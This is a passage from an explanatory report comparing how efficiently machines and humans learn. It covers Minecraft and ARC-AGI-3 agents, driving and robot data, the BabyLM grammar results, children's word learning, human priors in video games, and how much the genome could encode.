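The Dreamer agents use imagined practice in a much larger world. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. A player has to make thousands of decisions in the right order to find a diamond, and almost none of them bring a reward.

Dreamer 4 (2025) collected diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the real game. Its developers trained a video model on 2,500 hours of play that paid contractors had recorded, along with their mouse movements and key presses, and the agent then practised entirely inside the model. Earlier agents that learned by copying recorded play used about 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. When the developers kept the mouse movements and key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the model still learned most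 of what it had learned from the full set about how actions change the game.

A hundredfold saving is large, but 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work, and the contractors already knew how to play. Dreamer 4 did not have to discover that diamonds lie underground or which tools to make first, because its training data showed people doing these things. Its result is evidence that a machine can learn a difficult skill from a moderate amount of other people's experience, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a machine could learn such a skill on its own.

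### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The tests above give an agent a fixed amount of practice and ask how well it plays afterwards. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures learning during play. A model faces games it hasn't seen before, and its score depends on how many actions it takes to work them out. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes the rule. For each level the agent clears,

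level score = (actions people took ÷ actions the agent took)².

The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to agent actions, squared, which penalises sample inefficiency heavily. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it gets 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 200, it gets 1 per cent. The game's score is an average over all its levels, with later levels counting for more, so any level the agent never clears lowers the result.

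People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When it appeared, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026 revision). In July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 30.16 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's score depended on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its replies. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

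The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models. If Astra had cleared every level at the same rate, that score would mean it took about a quarter more actions than people, while the 99.9 per cent score would mean it took practically no more. The model and the games were the same, so the difference came from the software around the model, perhaps because a model repeats actions when it loses track of what it has tried.

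This gap closed in six months, much faster than any other learning gap that researchers have measured in games. But the score covers only the last stage of learning. It leaves out the training on an enormous corpus that Astra had before it saw its first level, and the computation it used to reason between actions.

Agents that rely on learning the rules during play still do badly. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* tested an agent called WARC on 25 public games, with a thousand actions in each. In six games, WARC was 40 to 100 percentage points more likely to clear the first level when its world model kept learning during play than when the model was frozen. But its efficiency score, out of 100, was only 0.31 points higher than that of its exploration routine alone.

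### Driving

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver in control, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. Those totals are about 330,000 times and 17 million times the teenager's distance.

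Patel also compares Waymo's and Tesla's driving with the teenager's whole life. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, which he concludes is still three to four orders of magnitude less than the two companies have needed. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total comes to 330 million hours, about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life and within his range. Waymo's comes to 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times. Including the billions of simulated miles Waymo has also trained on would bring its ratio closer to his estimate.

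Mileage is a poor measure of how much practice the cars needed, however. They drove many of those miles after they had learned to drive, and the companies did not necessarily train on all of them. The companies also want to know how their cars handle rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van, which a human learner may never encounter in 20 hours of practice. These ratios are probably closer to upper limits than to estimates.

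Byrnes proposed a test that avoids this problem. He asked whether any known learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car at human level in 30 hours. He thinks none can, because this approach would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so somebody would have used it already. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but doubted that the approach would be easy, partly because a model that learned this way might be too large to run in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while the servers that run leading language models have about 1,100.

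The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried it. Two years of driving day and night would be 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as the lessons in Byrnes's test but less than a fifth of the time a sixteen-year-old has spent awake.

Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software inside learned simulators, as the Dreamer agents do. This was the most helpful method for Minecraft, but by itself it hasn't enabled software to learn to drive with as little practice as a human.

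### Robot control

Patel writes that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. Developers record such sessions as training data, but he says that even millions of hours of recordings haven't taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. If an operator needs ten hours to learn, a million hours of demonstrations is 100,000 times as much practice. That ratio is a lower limit, because the robots haven't yet reached the operator's level.

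The operator has an easier problem, however, because she already knows what a wet cloth does when lifted by a corner and has to learn only how the controls move the arm. The robot's software has to learn about the cloth too. Patel's comparison is a good measure of how far robots are from being useful, but it reflects both how fast people learn to control a new body and what they already know about objects.

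Wang and colleagues cite a simulated robot-hand controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes by sight. EfficientZero V2 learned to balance a pole or make a simulated four-legged body walk in 50,000 to 200,000 interactions. Those tasks are simpler than turning objects, and the study didn't compare the agent with people learning the same tasks, so the results show progress among machines but not how far machines are from people.

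### Repeated attempts in language model training

Reinforcement learning is also a growing part of how companies train language models. The repeated attempts that Patel described are part of a method called GRPO. It scores every attempt at a problem and adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The model makes 200 to 2,000 attempts at each problem where a student makes two, so it practises each one 100 to 1,000 times as much, and it also gets far more problems.

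Patel regards a pretrained model's need for hundreds of experts as better evidence of inefficient learning than the size of the corpus. A pretrained model is no longer a beginner, so this need is harder to excuse than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, which might be the machine's substitute for evolution and childhood. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

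The number of attempts may exaggerate the difference, because companies have little reason to reduce that number. According to the LessWrong essay, they concentrate on mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes little compute. Running the real test often takes less compute than predicting the result with a learned simulator. The essay adds that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. The model keeps that knowledge only while the instructions are in its context, whereas training has to change its parameters permanently.

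Each attempt these models make is itself computation, so the argument that needing more samples means needing more operations is most direct for them. Driving data takes time to collect on real roads, and Atari frames took almost no compute to generate, but a thousand more attempts at a proof mean generating a thousand more proofs.

### How far and how fast the gap has closed

Atari games have the longest record of progress. In 2015, DQN needed about 926 hours of play to reach a median near the human score, and in 2021 EfficientZero did slightly better with two hours. The practice needed fell about 500 times in less than seven years, halving roughly every nine months. Progress on the same test has since slowed. The median rose from 1.09 to 1.29 times the human score between 2021 and 2024, and the agents of 2025 and 2026 described above did not reach that level. In games where rewards come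 often, machines now learn as much as the human tester did from the same practice, and often much more, but where rewards are rare, as in Private Eye, they still learn almost nothing in two hours.

Pretrained language models narrowed a different gap with humans much faster, going from almost no score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to somewhere near human efficiency by September. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games where a model can reason about what it has seen. Language models did much worse in *AI GameStore*, which used games made for people to enjoy, but it tested models from before that rise, so it isn't clear how far the improvement extends.

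The data on driving and robot control are too poor to estimate how fast sample efficiency is improving. The available figures are cumulative totals of miles and hours, which rise every year whether or not the machines learn more from each mile or hour.

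## What happens when a language model gets only a child's worth of words?

A language model gets roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child, but it may need far fewer. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child gets and measure how well it learns the language. If it does nearly as well as a person, models need most of the extra text for something other than learning the language. If it does much worse, the shortfall must come from how the model learns, what the child knew at the start, or what the child experiences besides words.

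### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM competition has tested this every year since 2023. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which 31 teams submitted 162 models. One track allowed 100 million words of English, the organisers' rounded-up figure for what a child hears during childhood, and another allowed 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. A third track let teams add pictures, sound or music to the 100 million words. More than half of the corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles, and only 5 per cent was recorded conversation with young children.

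The main test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A language model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Other tests cover understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers' baseline models did no better than chance on these tests until they had extra training on labelled examples, so every team gave its models that training.

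### Which changes helped

ELC-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2023. Like the older model BERT, it learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Unlike in BERT, each layer receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. The model was trained on the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times. Repeated passes did not count toward the word limit, so teams could use more computation to get better scores. Other teams improved their scores by using shorter passages, or by having one model learn from another trained on the same corpus. The winner of the third track spliced together chunks of text from different places, and so got as many training samples from 100 million words as 4 billion words would normally provide.

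The most popular idea was curriculum learning, which means ordering the data from easy to hard. Thirteen teams tried it. They sorted sentences by length, by how common the words were or by how complex the grammar was, and some teams enlarged the vocabulary in stages. Most found no consistent improvement. One team compared many orderings with careful controls, and none helped across the tests. Adding pictures or sound did not reliably help either.

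*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that curriculum learning failed again and that models trained with more FLOP tended to score higher. The winner, GPT-BERT, kept much of the ELC-BERT design but also learned to predict the next word from the earlier ones alone. Only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM corpus and the rest from two other collections, so about 10 per cent of it was speech addressed to children.

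In the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes over the data. The two winners started from GPT-BERT and hid common words less often, so training focused on harder predictions. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, also found that the order of the data can matter a lot when a program sets it by measuring how each example affects the model's predictions. No parent could order a child's experience that way, so this finding is more useful for training machines than for understanding how children learn.

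Another entry in the third round replaced some of the training text with feedback. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model write stories and a larger model, Llama 3.1, score them for readability, coherence and creativity. They then trained the small model to earn higher scores. A model trained on 90 million words of text and then on a million words of this interactive training wrote better-rated stories than one trained on 500 million words of text. The researchers therefore equated a million words of interactive training with 410 million words of ordinary training.

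That ratio is less impressive than it looks. The experiment's corpus held 90 million words, so the 410 million were further passes over text the model had already seen. The million words also exclude the 331,200 stories that the model wrote for practice. The same Llama model gave the rewards and judged the final stories, and it had learned from trillions of words. The small model's grammar scores hardly changed, though its score for keeping track of the people and objects in a passage rose slightly, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent.

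*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the current round, which adds a track for models that learn several languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75 per cent on 6 May. The round's tests now also compare the models with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026).

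### Grammar scores and the human baseline

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects BLiMP scores from models trained on different amounts of text. The table combines its figures with those of the BabyLM organisers.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | 73% | 80% |
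| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| 2025 winners, at most ten passes | 71% | 77% |

The human baseline is 88.6 per cent, so GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of it. The 2025 winners did worse than GPT-BERT even though they were built on it, probably because of the limit on passes over the training data. Most of the learning happens early. MiniBERTa scored 59 per cent after a million words, gained 14 points from the next nine million, and only 7 from the 90 million after that.

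A much larger corpus doesn't help much with this test. Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, scored 84 per cent, a point below ELC-BERT, despite having about 15,000 times as much text. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. A model with twice that much text gets close to the adult baseline, so for judgements of this kind the gap in samples looks more like a small multiple than a factor of 100,000. We can't give an exact figure, because none of the models in the table reached the baseline.

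Warstadt and colleagues also report that ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 on the combined score, by 0.74 to 0.71, but this is weak evidence that the small model learned more. The whole lead comes from a test of whether a model extends a grammatical pattern or a superficial one when its training examples fit both. On that test, which is scored from −1 to 1, ELC-BERT got 0.47 and Llama 2 got 0.26. Bazin and colleagues report no more than 0.10 for ELC-BERT on it, and later rounds dropped the test. Without it, ELC-BERT's combined score would be about 0.81 and Llama 2's about 0.82. Llama 2 also did the understanding tasks from examples in its prompt, while the small models had extra training on them.

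### Why these scores may flatter the models

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is easier than using a language, because the model doesn't have to write a sentence or notice an error in one it sees on its own. As Bazin and colleagues point out, people can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing the correct version. The highest-scoring models also learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, which people can't do when they speak. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, and when trained on 100 million words it scored lower than ELC-BERT did with 10 million.

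The organisers also removed any test sentence containing a word that appeared fewer than two times in the smaller corpus. That is reasonable for testing grammar alone, but it means the models were never tested on unfamiliar words.

A language model can gain some accuracy on grammar tests from very little text. Feng and Frank trained a small GPT-2 model on 25,000 words of recorded family conversation, which a child might hear in less than a week. Its score on Zorro, a test like BLiMP with simpler vocabulary, rose from 48.4 per cent before training to 59.4 per cent after. The gain came mostly from patterns among individual words and their neighbours rather than from broad rules such as subject-verb agreement.

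The human baseline may also be too low. It is based on 20 paid volunteers, who each judged 335 pairs. Individually, they agreed with the expected answer 88.6 per cent of the time, but their combined judgements agreed with it 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the errors were lapses of attention or differences of opinion. GPT-BERT is about 10 points below that combined score.

Warstadt and colleagues defend the method. Linguists and cognitive scientists use pairs of this kind to find out what people know about grammar, so a high score probably reflects real generalisation. The pairing also helps because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its meaning, and comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning removes most of that effect. Wilcox (2025) similarly argues that models in the first round learned robust generalisations from a human-sized corpus, though by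 methods that don't resemble a child's.

The gap is larger for harder grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim is asleep" into a question, English speakers move "is" from the main clause to the front, which gives "Is the dog that can swim asleep?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Can the dog that swim is asleep?" Bazin and colleagues report a test of this rule on two networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children. The transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, followed the correct rule in 26 per cent of cases, and an older kind of network did so in 15 per cent.

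PoSH-Bench tests several constructions that linguists think children could hardly learn from what they hear. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent when trained on 10 million words and 69 per cent on 50 million, and on questions it stayed close to chance at every size. More text within this range of sizes may not fix this, since the models did badly on the same constructions at each size.

### What models don't learn from a child's worth of words

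The second BabyLM round included EWoK, a test of knowledge about everyday physical and social situations. The model must choose which of two continuations makes sense in a given context, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model scored 58.4 per cent. Models in the same competition got near-human scores on grammar, so a hundred million words may be enough to learn most of the rules of grammar but not much about the world.

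In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) found the same split with much less text. They used transcripts from an earlier release of the home recordings that Feng and Frank studied, covering children between 6 and 36 months old. They trained one model on each of 20 families' transcripts, and others on mixtures of several families' transcripts. The transcripts averaged about 142,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million. The table shows the results for GPT-2.

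| Test | Average single family | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro, chance is 50%) | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with human ratings) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Inheriting properties, such as from animals to a new kind of animal (chance is 50%) | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| World knowledge (EWoK, chance is 50%) | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Training on twenty times as much text raised the grammar score by 12 points but did not improve world knowledge. These corpora contain far fewer words than a child encounters growing up, so this result doesn't show that models can't learn about the world from text. Large language models have learned a great deal about it from text alone.

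It is hard to say how much of this is due to inefficient learning, because children also learn about the world by seeing and handling things that the transcripts rarely describe. But the BabyLM teams that added pictures didn't gain much, so more kinds of input may not help until models can use them better.

### Whose words, and how many different speakers

A child hears mostly the speech of one household, while BabyLM's corpus mixes many sources. Feng and Frank tested whether this difference matters by training 144 models, each on 100,000 words from a single child's recordings. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home much better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. Words that had never appeared in the model's training text made up only 6 per cent of the test but accounted for 95 per cent of this advantage. Some of these words were probably names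 and household expressions.

They then held the total at 100,000 words and drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on more children predicted a pooled sample of speech better, and those trained on eighteen needed about 0.36 fewer bits per word than those trained on one. Grammar scores showed no clear trend, and a repeat with 250,000 words gave mixed results. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words predicted speech about as well as GPT-2 until the corpus reached roughly a million words, or half that with better training settings.

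The source of the text also matters less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 61 per cent on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that children and models learn differently, since a model of how children learn should be sensitive to the kind of language a child hears. The result might also mean that BLiMP tests something a model can learn from almost any English text.

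### Children learn faster as they go

Adults and older children can often learn a word after hearing it once or twice. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether children learn words this quickly from the start. He used checklists on which parents marked the words their children said. The data covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three checklists from different ages.

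He fitted a model in which each child has an ability that grows with age and each word has a difficulty:

ability = starting efficiency + κ × log(age ÷ reference age) + constant

The odds that a child says a given word rise as her ability increases relative to the word's difficulty. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to listening time, so every word heard counts the same at any age. If κ is above 1, words heard later count for more. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Between 20 and 22 months, a child's total listening time grows by a tenth. With κ at 1, the odds that she says a particular word would also grow by a tenth, but with κ at 10.6 they grow 2.7 times.

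To compare language models with children, Frank trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of recorded speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how quickly each word became easier for the model to predict. The values of κ clustered around 1, which means learning did not accelerate. That could have been an effect of repeated passes over the same text, so he also trained separate models on corpora from half a million to 24 million words, and again found no acceleration. When he applied the same word-by-word method to the children, their κ values were still high.

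This fits what researchers already knew about scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. A common one is

L = E + B ÷ D^β

where L is the model's error, D is the amount of data, E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data removes the same share of the error above E, whether it takes the model from one million words to two or from ten million to twenty. Frank found that children's returns, converted to a similar measure, went up as they heard more.

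The value of κ probably overstates how much better children get at learning from words. Frank measured time by age, so κ also reflects everything else that develops in the first three years, including memory and the ability to pronounce words. A checklist of what a child says misses words she understands but can't say yet. Frank acknowledges that the result rests on the formula's fit and on parents' reports rather than on an experiment. But a correction would have to be very large to bring a value above 10 down to 1.

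Frank suggests two explanations. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they also use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. A preschooler who hears "the ibex is eating the grass" can infer that an ibex is an animal, but a toddler who knows fewer words can't. Large language models can similarly use a new word after reading its definition in the prompt. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without changing its parameters. Frank notes that this ability typically emerges only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

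If he is right, a child's advantage over a language model in learning words is small at first and grows with experience. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, which is not obviously better than a small language model. By three or four she needs only a few examples, while a model trained on the same number of words still learns each new one slowly. This would explain why the models in BabyLM come close to people on grammar that recurs in almost every sentence but fall behind on things a learner must pick up from a few mentions.

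## How much of the human advantage comes from evolution and earlier experience?

In many comparisons between people and machines, the person brings years of experience, while the machine often starts from random parameters. The person's learning speed is then a poor guide to how quickly they would learn from nothing. For example, a child may learn her thousandth word faster than her tenth because she already knows the others.

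A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it sees data from a new task. A good prior reduces the number of explanations worth considering, so a few observations are enough to choose between them. People get their priors partly from evolution, through the genome, and partly from what they have learned since birth. Lifetime totals of the samples a brain receives and the operations it performs already include everything learned since birth, and leave out only what evolution supplied.

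### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on prior knowledge by changing a game they had built so that this knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and reaches a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or the shortest route through it, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

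| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders work only with an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture hides which surfaces can bear weight | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 | 9,400 |
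| Same hidden surfaces, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks all over the platforms | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players relied most on very general knowledge. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the key and the door, which also made the game harder. Players did much worse still when decoys hid which blocks were objects. Dubey and colleagues noted that babies acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Infants expect objects to move as connected wholes at about two months, but they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Evolution is therefore a more plausible source for the idea of an object than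 for the idea that keys open doors.

Even in the hardest version, players could still use a lot of what they knew, such as that things fall downward and that the left arrow moves the character left. Rotating the screen by 90 degrees, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time for the original game to about three minutes. The researchers also made a version that combined hidden cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they found it extremely hard even after playing earlier versions hundreds of times. The 20-minute average may also be too low, because many people gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average may leave them out.

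In a smaller version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. A reinforcement learning agent with an extra reward for curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases, which is about 1,300 times as many as people who could recognise the objects and about 600 times as many as people who couldn't.

Hiding every visual cue slowed people elevenfold in the larger game. If it did the same in the smaller one, people would still learn more than 100 times faster than the agent. The remaining difference could come from knowledge that players kept or from a better way of learning. This experiment can't separate the two, because nobody can remove everything an adult already knows.

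The agent also had a prior. It took nearly twice as long when things that worked the same way no longer looked similar, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar-looking patches of an image as meaning similar things.

Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 players walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

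### Giving a machine what players know

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did roughly the reverse. They gave a program some of the concepts that people bring to games and tested whether it learned as fast as people do. The program, EMPA, receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret an image. It also has a built-in language for describing games, in which objects of a given kind behave alike. They may stay still, drift, chase or flee, and when two objects touch, one of 14 kinds of event can happen, such as one destroying the other. A game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

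EMPA starts without knowing which of these rules apply, and it learns them as it plays.

1. It scores possible descriptions of the game by how well they explain what has happened so far.
2. It plans routes to objects whose effects it hasn't yet seen, and touches them.
3. It simulates sequences of actions with the most probable description, looking for one that wins or gets closer to winning.

With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6e37 different games, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. A single collision can provide as much information as nearly four such answers. A network that starts from random parameters and raw pixels has far more possibilities to narrow down.

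The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games of four to six levels each, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied at random between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured efficiency with the formula

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game, where the player must fetch a key while avoiding fast creatures, people and EMPA won every level within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and still hadn't won the fifth after a million.

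EMPA's speed depended on how it explored and planned, as well as on its concepts. When Tsividis and colleagues made it explore by random moves, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win many games, about as often as DDQN did. People seem to plan in a similar way. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectured that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a new goal with little or no further learning, which would be hard without a model of the game to plan with.

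One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that EMPA shows people's speed comes largely from their priors, since a known learning method matched them once it had good priors. Byrnes replied that EMPA isn't a deep learning program, so it can't explain why deep learning needs so much data. He is right that no one has shown a neural network with the same concepts would learn as quickly. But EMPA shows that people's speed in these games doesn't require an unknown learning method.

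The result may not extend far beyond such games, because the designers wrote all 90 in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether the approach would work in a world that fits EMPA's concepts less well. They also left open where people get such concepts and whether machines could learn them from experience alone.

### Could the genome hold a pretrained model?

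If evolution had already trained the brain, we should compare a newborn with a pretrained model rather than a random one. The genome limits how much training it could have passed on. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store:

3e9 letters × 2 bits = 6e9 bits = 750 megabytes.

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome assumes one byte per DNA letter, though two bits are enough. Patel notes that only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, which comes to 7.5 to 15 megabytes at two bits per letter. Some of the rest controls when genes are active, so the useful amount is larger, but much of it is unrelated to the brain.

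The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. To name one neuron out of 1e11 takes about 37 bits. With 1e14 synapses, the list would take up

1e14 × 37 bits = 3.7e15 bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A complete list is possible only for very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and 8 kilobytes would be enough to record where each synapse leads.

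The genome is also too small to hold a leading language model. Patel estimates that such models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, those parameters would take up more than 6,000 times as much space as the genome.

A small genome could still encode a useful starting network, because a short recipe can generate a large network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes programs in which a small "genomic" network produces the weights of a much larger one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a simple genome could give rise to circuits with rich innate behaviour. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated networks did as well as directly trained ones on two small tasks.

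But such a genetic recipe can store only regular patterns. One short rule for detecting edges, for example, can apply across the whole visual field. The vocabulary of English and the side effects of thousands of drugs don't follow from any short rule, and they change too quickly for evolution to encode. Evolution could have prepared the brain to learn a language, but it can't have supplied most of what a language model learns from its corpus.

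### Wiring rules and innate rewards

Zador argued that the genome stores rules for wiring the brain. Some rules produce complete behaviours. Deer mice dig the burrows typical of their species even when mothers of another species raise them, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Other rules prepare the animal to learn. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, using cells that respond to particular places, but they still have to learn which cells stand for which places. Zador suggested that the language areas of the human brain may work similarly, with innate circuits that let a child quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of any language.

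On this view, human learning has two loops. Evolution slowly adjusts the rules over generations, and each individual learns quickly within a lifetime. Training a neural network from random parameters has to do the work of both, so Zador thought it misleading to compare this training only with what an animal learns after birth.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks evolution's main contribution may have been to determine what the brain is trained to do. In machine learning, a loss function measures a model's error, which training then reduces. Language models mostly use a simple one that scores how well they predict the next token. Marblestone told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that evolution may have built many specialised loss and reward functions, which act on different brain areas at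 different ages. Patel observed that these would fit in a small genome, because a reward function can be a single line of code. At 100 characters a line, a thousand of them would take up 100 kilobytes.

Marblestone drew on a theory by Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and an older part that supplies instincts and rewards. Marblestone used the fear of spiders to explain the theory.

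1. The older part has crude senses of its own. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it triggers a flinch, which also acts as a penalty.
2. A region of the learning part is trained to predict the flinch from everything else the brain represents.
3. Once a person has learned the word "spider", hearing that there is one on her back is enough to set off the prediction, and the fear comes with it.

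Evolution then has to specify only the crude detector and its connection to the part of the brain that learns. The person's own experience extends the response to situations that never arose during evolution, so a few innate signals can guide a lot of later learning.

The biological evidence for this is indirect. Surveys of cell types, mostly in mice, have found many more specialised types in the older brain regions than in the cortex. We would expect this if most of the genome's instructions for building the brain were for instincts, but the surveys don't show how the cells are connected or what they do. Marblestone called his emphasis on loss functions a hunch.

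Experiments with machines provide some support for innate rewards. The LessWrong essay describes the success of novelty rewards in agents such as Agent57 as the best evidence. According to the essay, however, Byrnes himself attributes most of the gap between brains and language models to an undiscovered learning method rather than to rewards. The BabyLM teams that reordered their data kept the same loss function, so their results don't test Marblestone's idea.

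Evolution also used a vast amount of computation to find these learning rules, which engineers would have to design or search for again. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* points out that the genome's size limits how complicated the human learning procedure can be, but that we can infer almost nothing from it about how hard such a procedure is to find.

### Prepared machines also learn quickly

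If priors explain much of the human advantage, machines with good priors should learn quickly too, and in some ways they do. According to the LessWrong essay, a leading language model often picks up a new notation from one example and follows the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase within a session. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's attention layers combine information from different parts of the prompt and change the model's internal signals until they encode a solution to the new task. Some researchers think this approximates gradient descent, but others dispute it.

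The essay compares this to a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal. She already has the idea of an animal, so she needs only the label. The same network can therefore look extremely inefficient when it starts from random parameters and very efficient after pretraining. GPT-6 Astra came fairly close to human efficiency in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which supports this explanation.

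In-context learning relies on pretraining with trillions of tokens. This pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood, and it contains about 100,000 times as many words as a childhood does. Fast learning after pretraining shows that a neural network can learn from a few examples, but it doesn't explain why the network needs so much more preparation than a human does.

### The cost of the next skill

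People and models can be compared on how they learn a new skill after the model's pretraining, when it is no longer a beginner. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each skill. According to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, they advertise for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to draft market research. Patel asks readers to imagine needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks to learn how to polish a Word file.

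The experts are needed partly because reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that a model already produces some of the time. A model that never solves a kind of task therefore needs human examples first.

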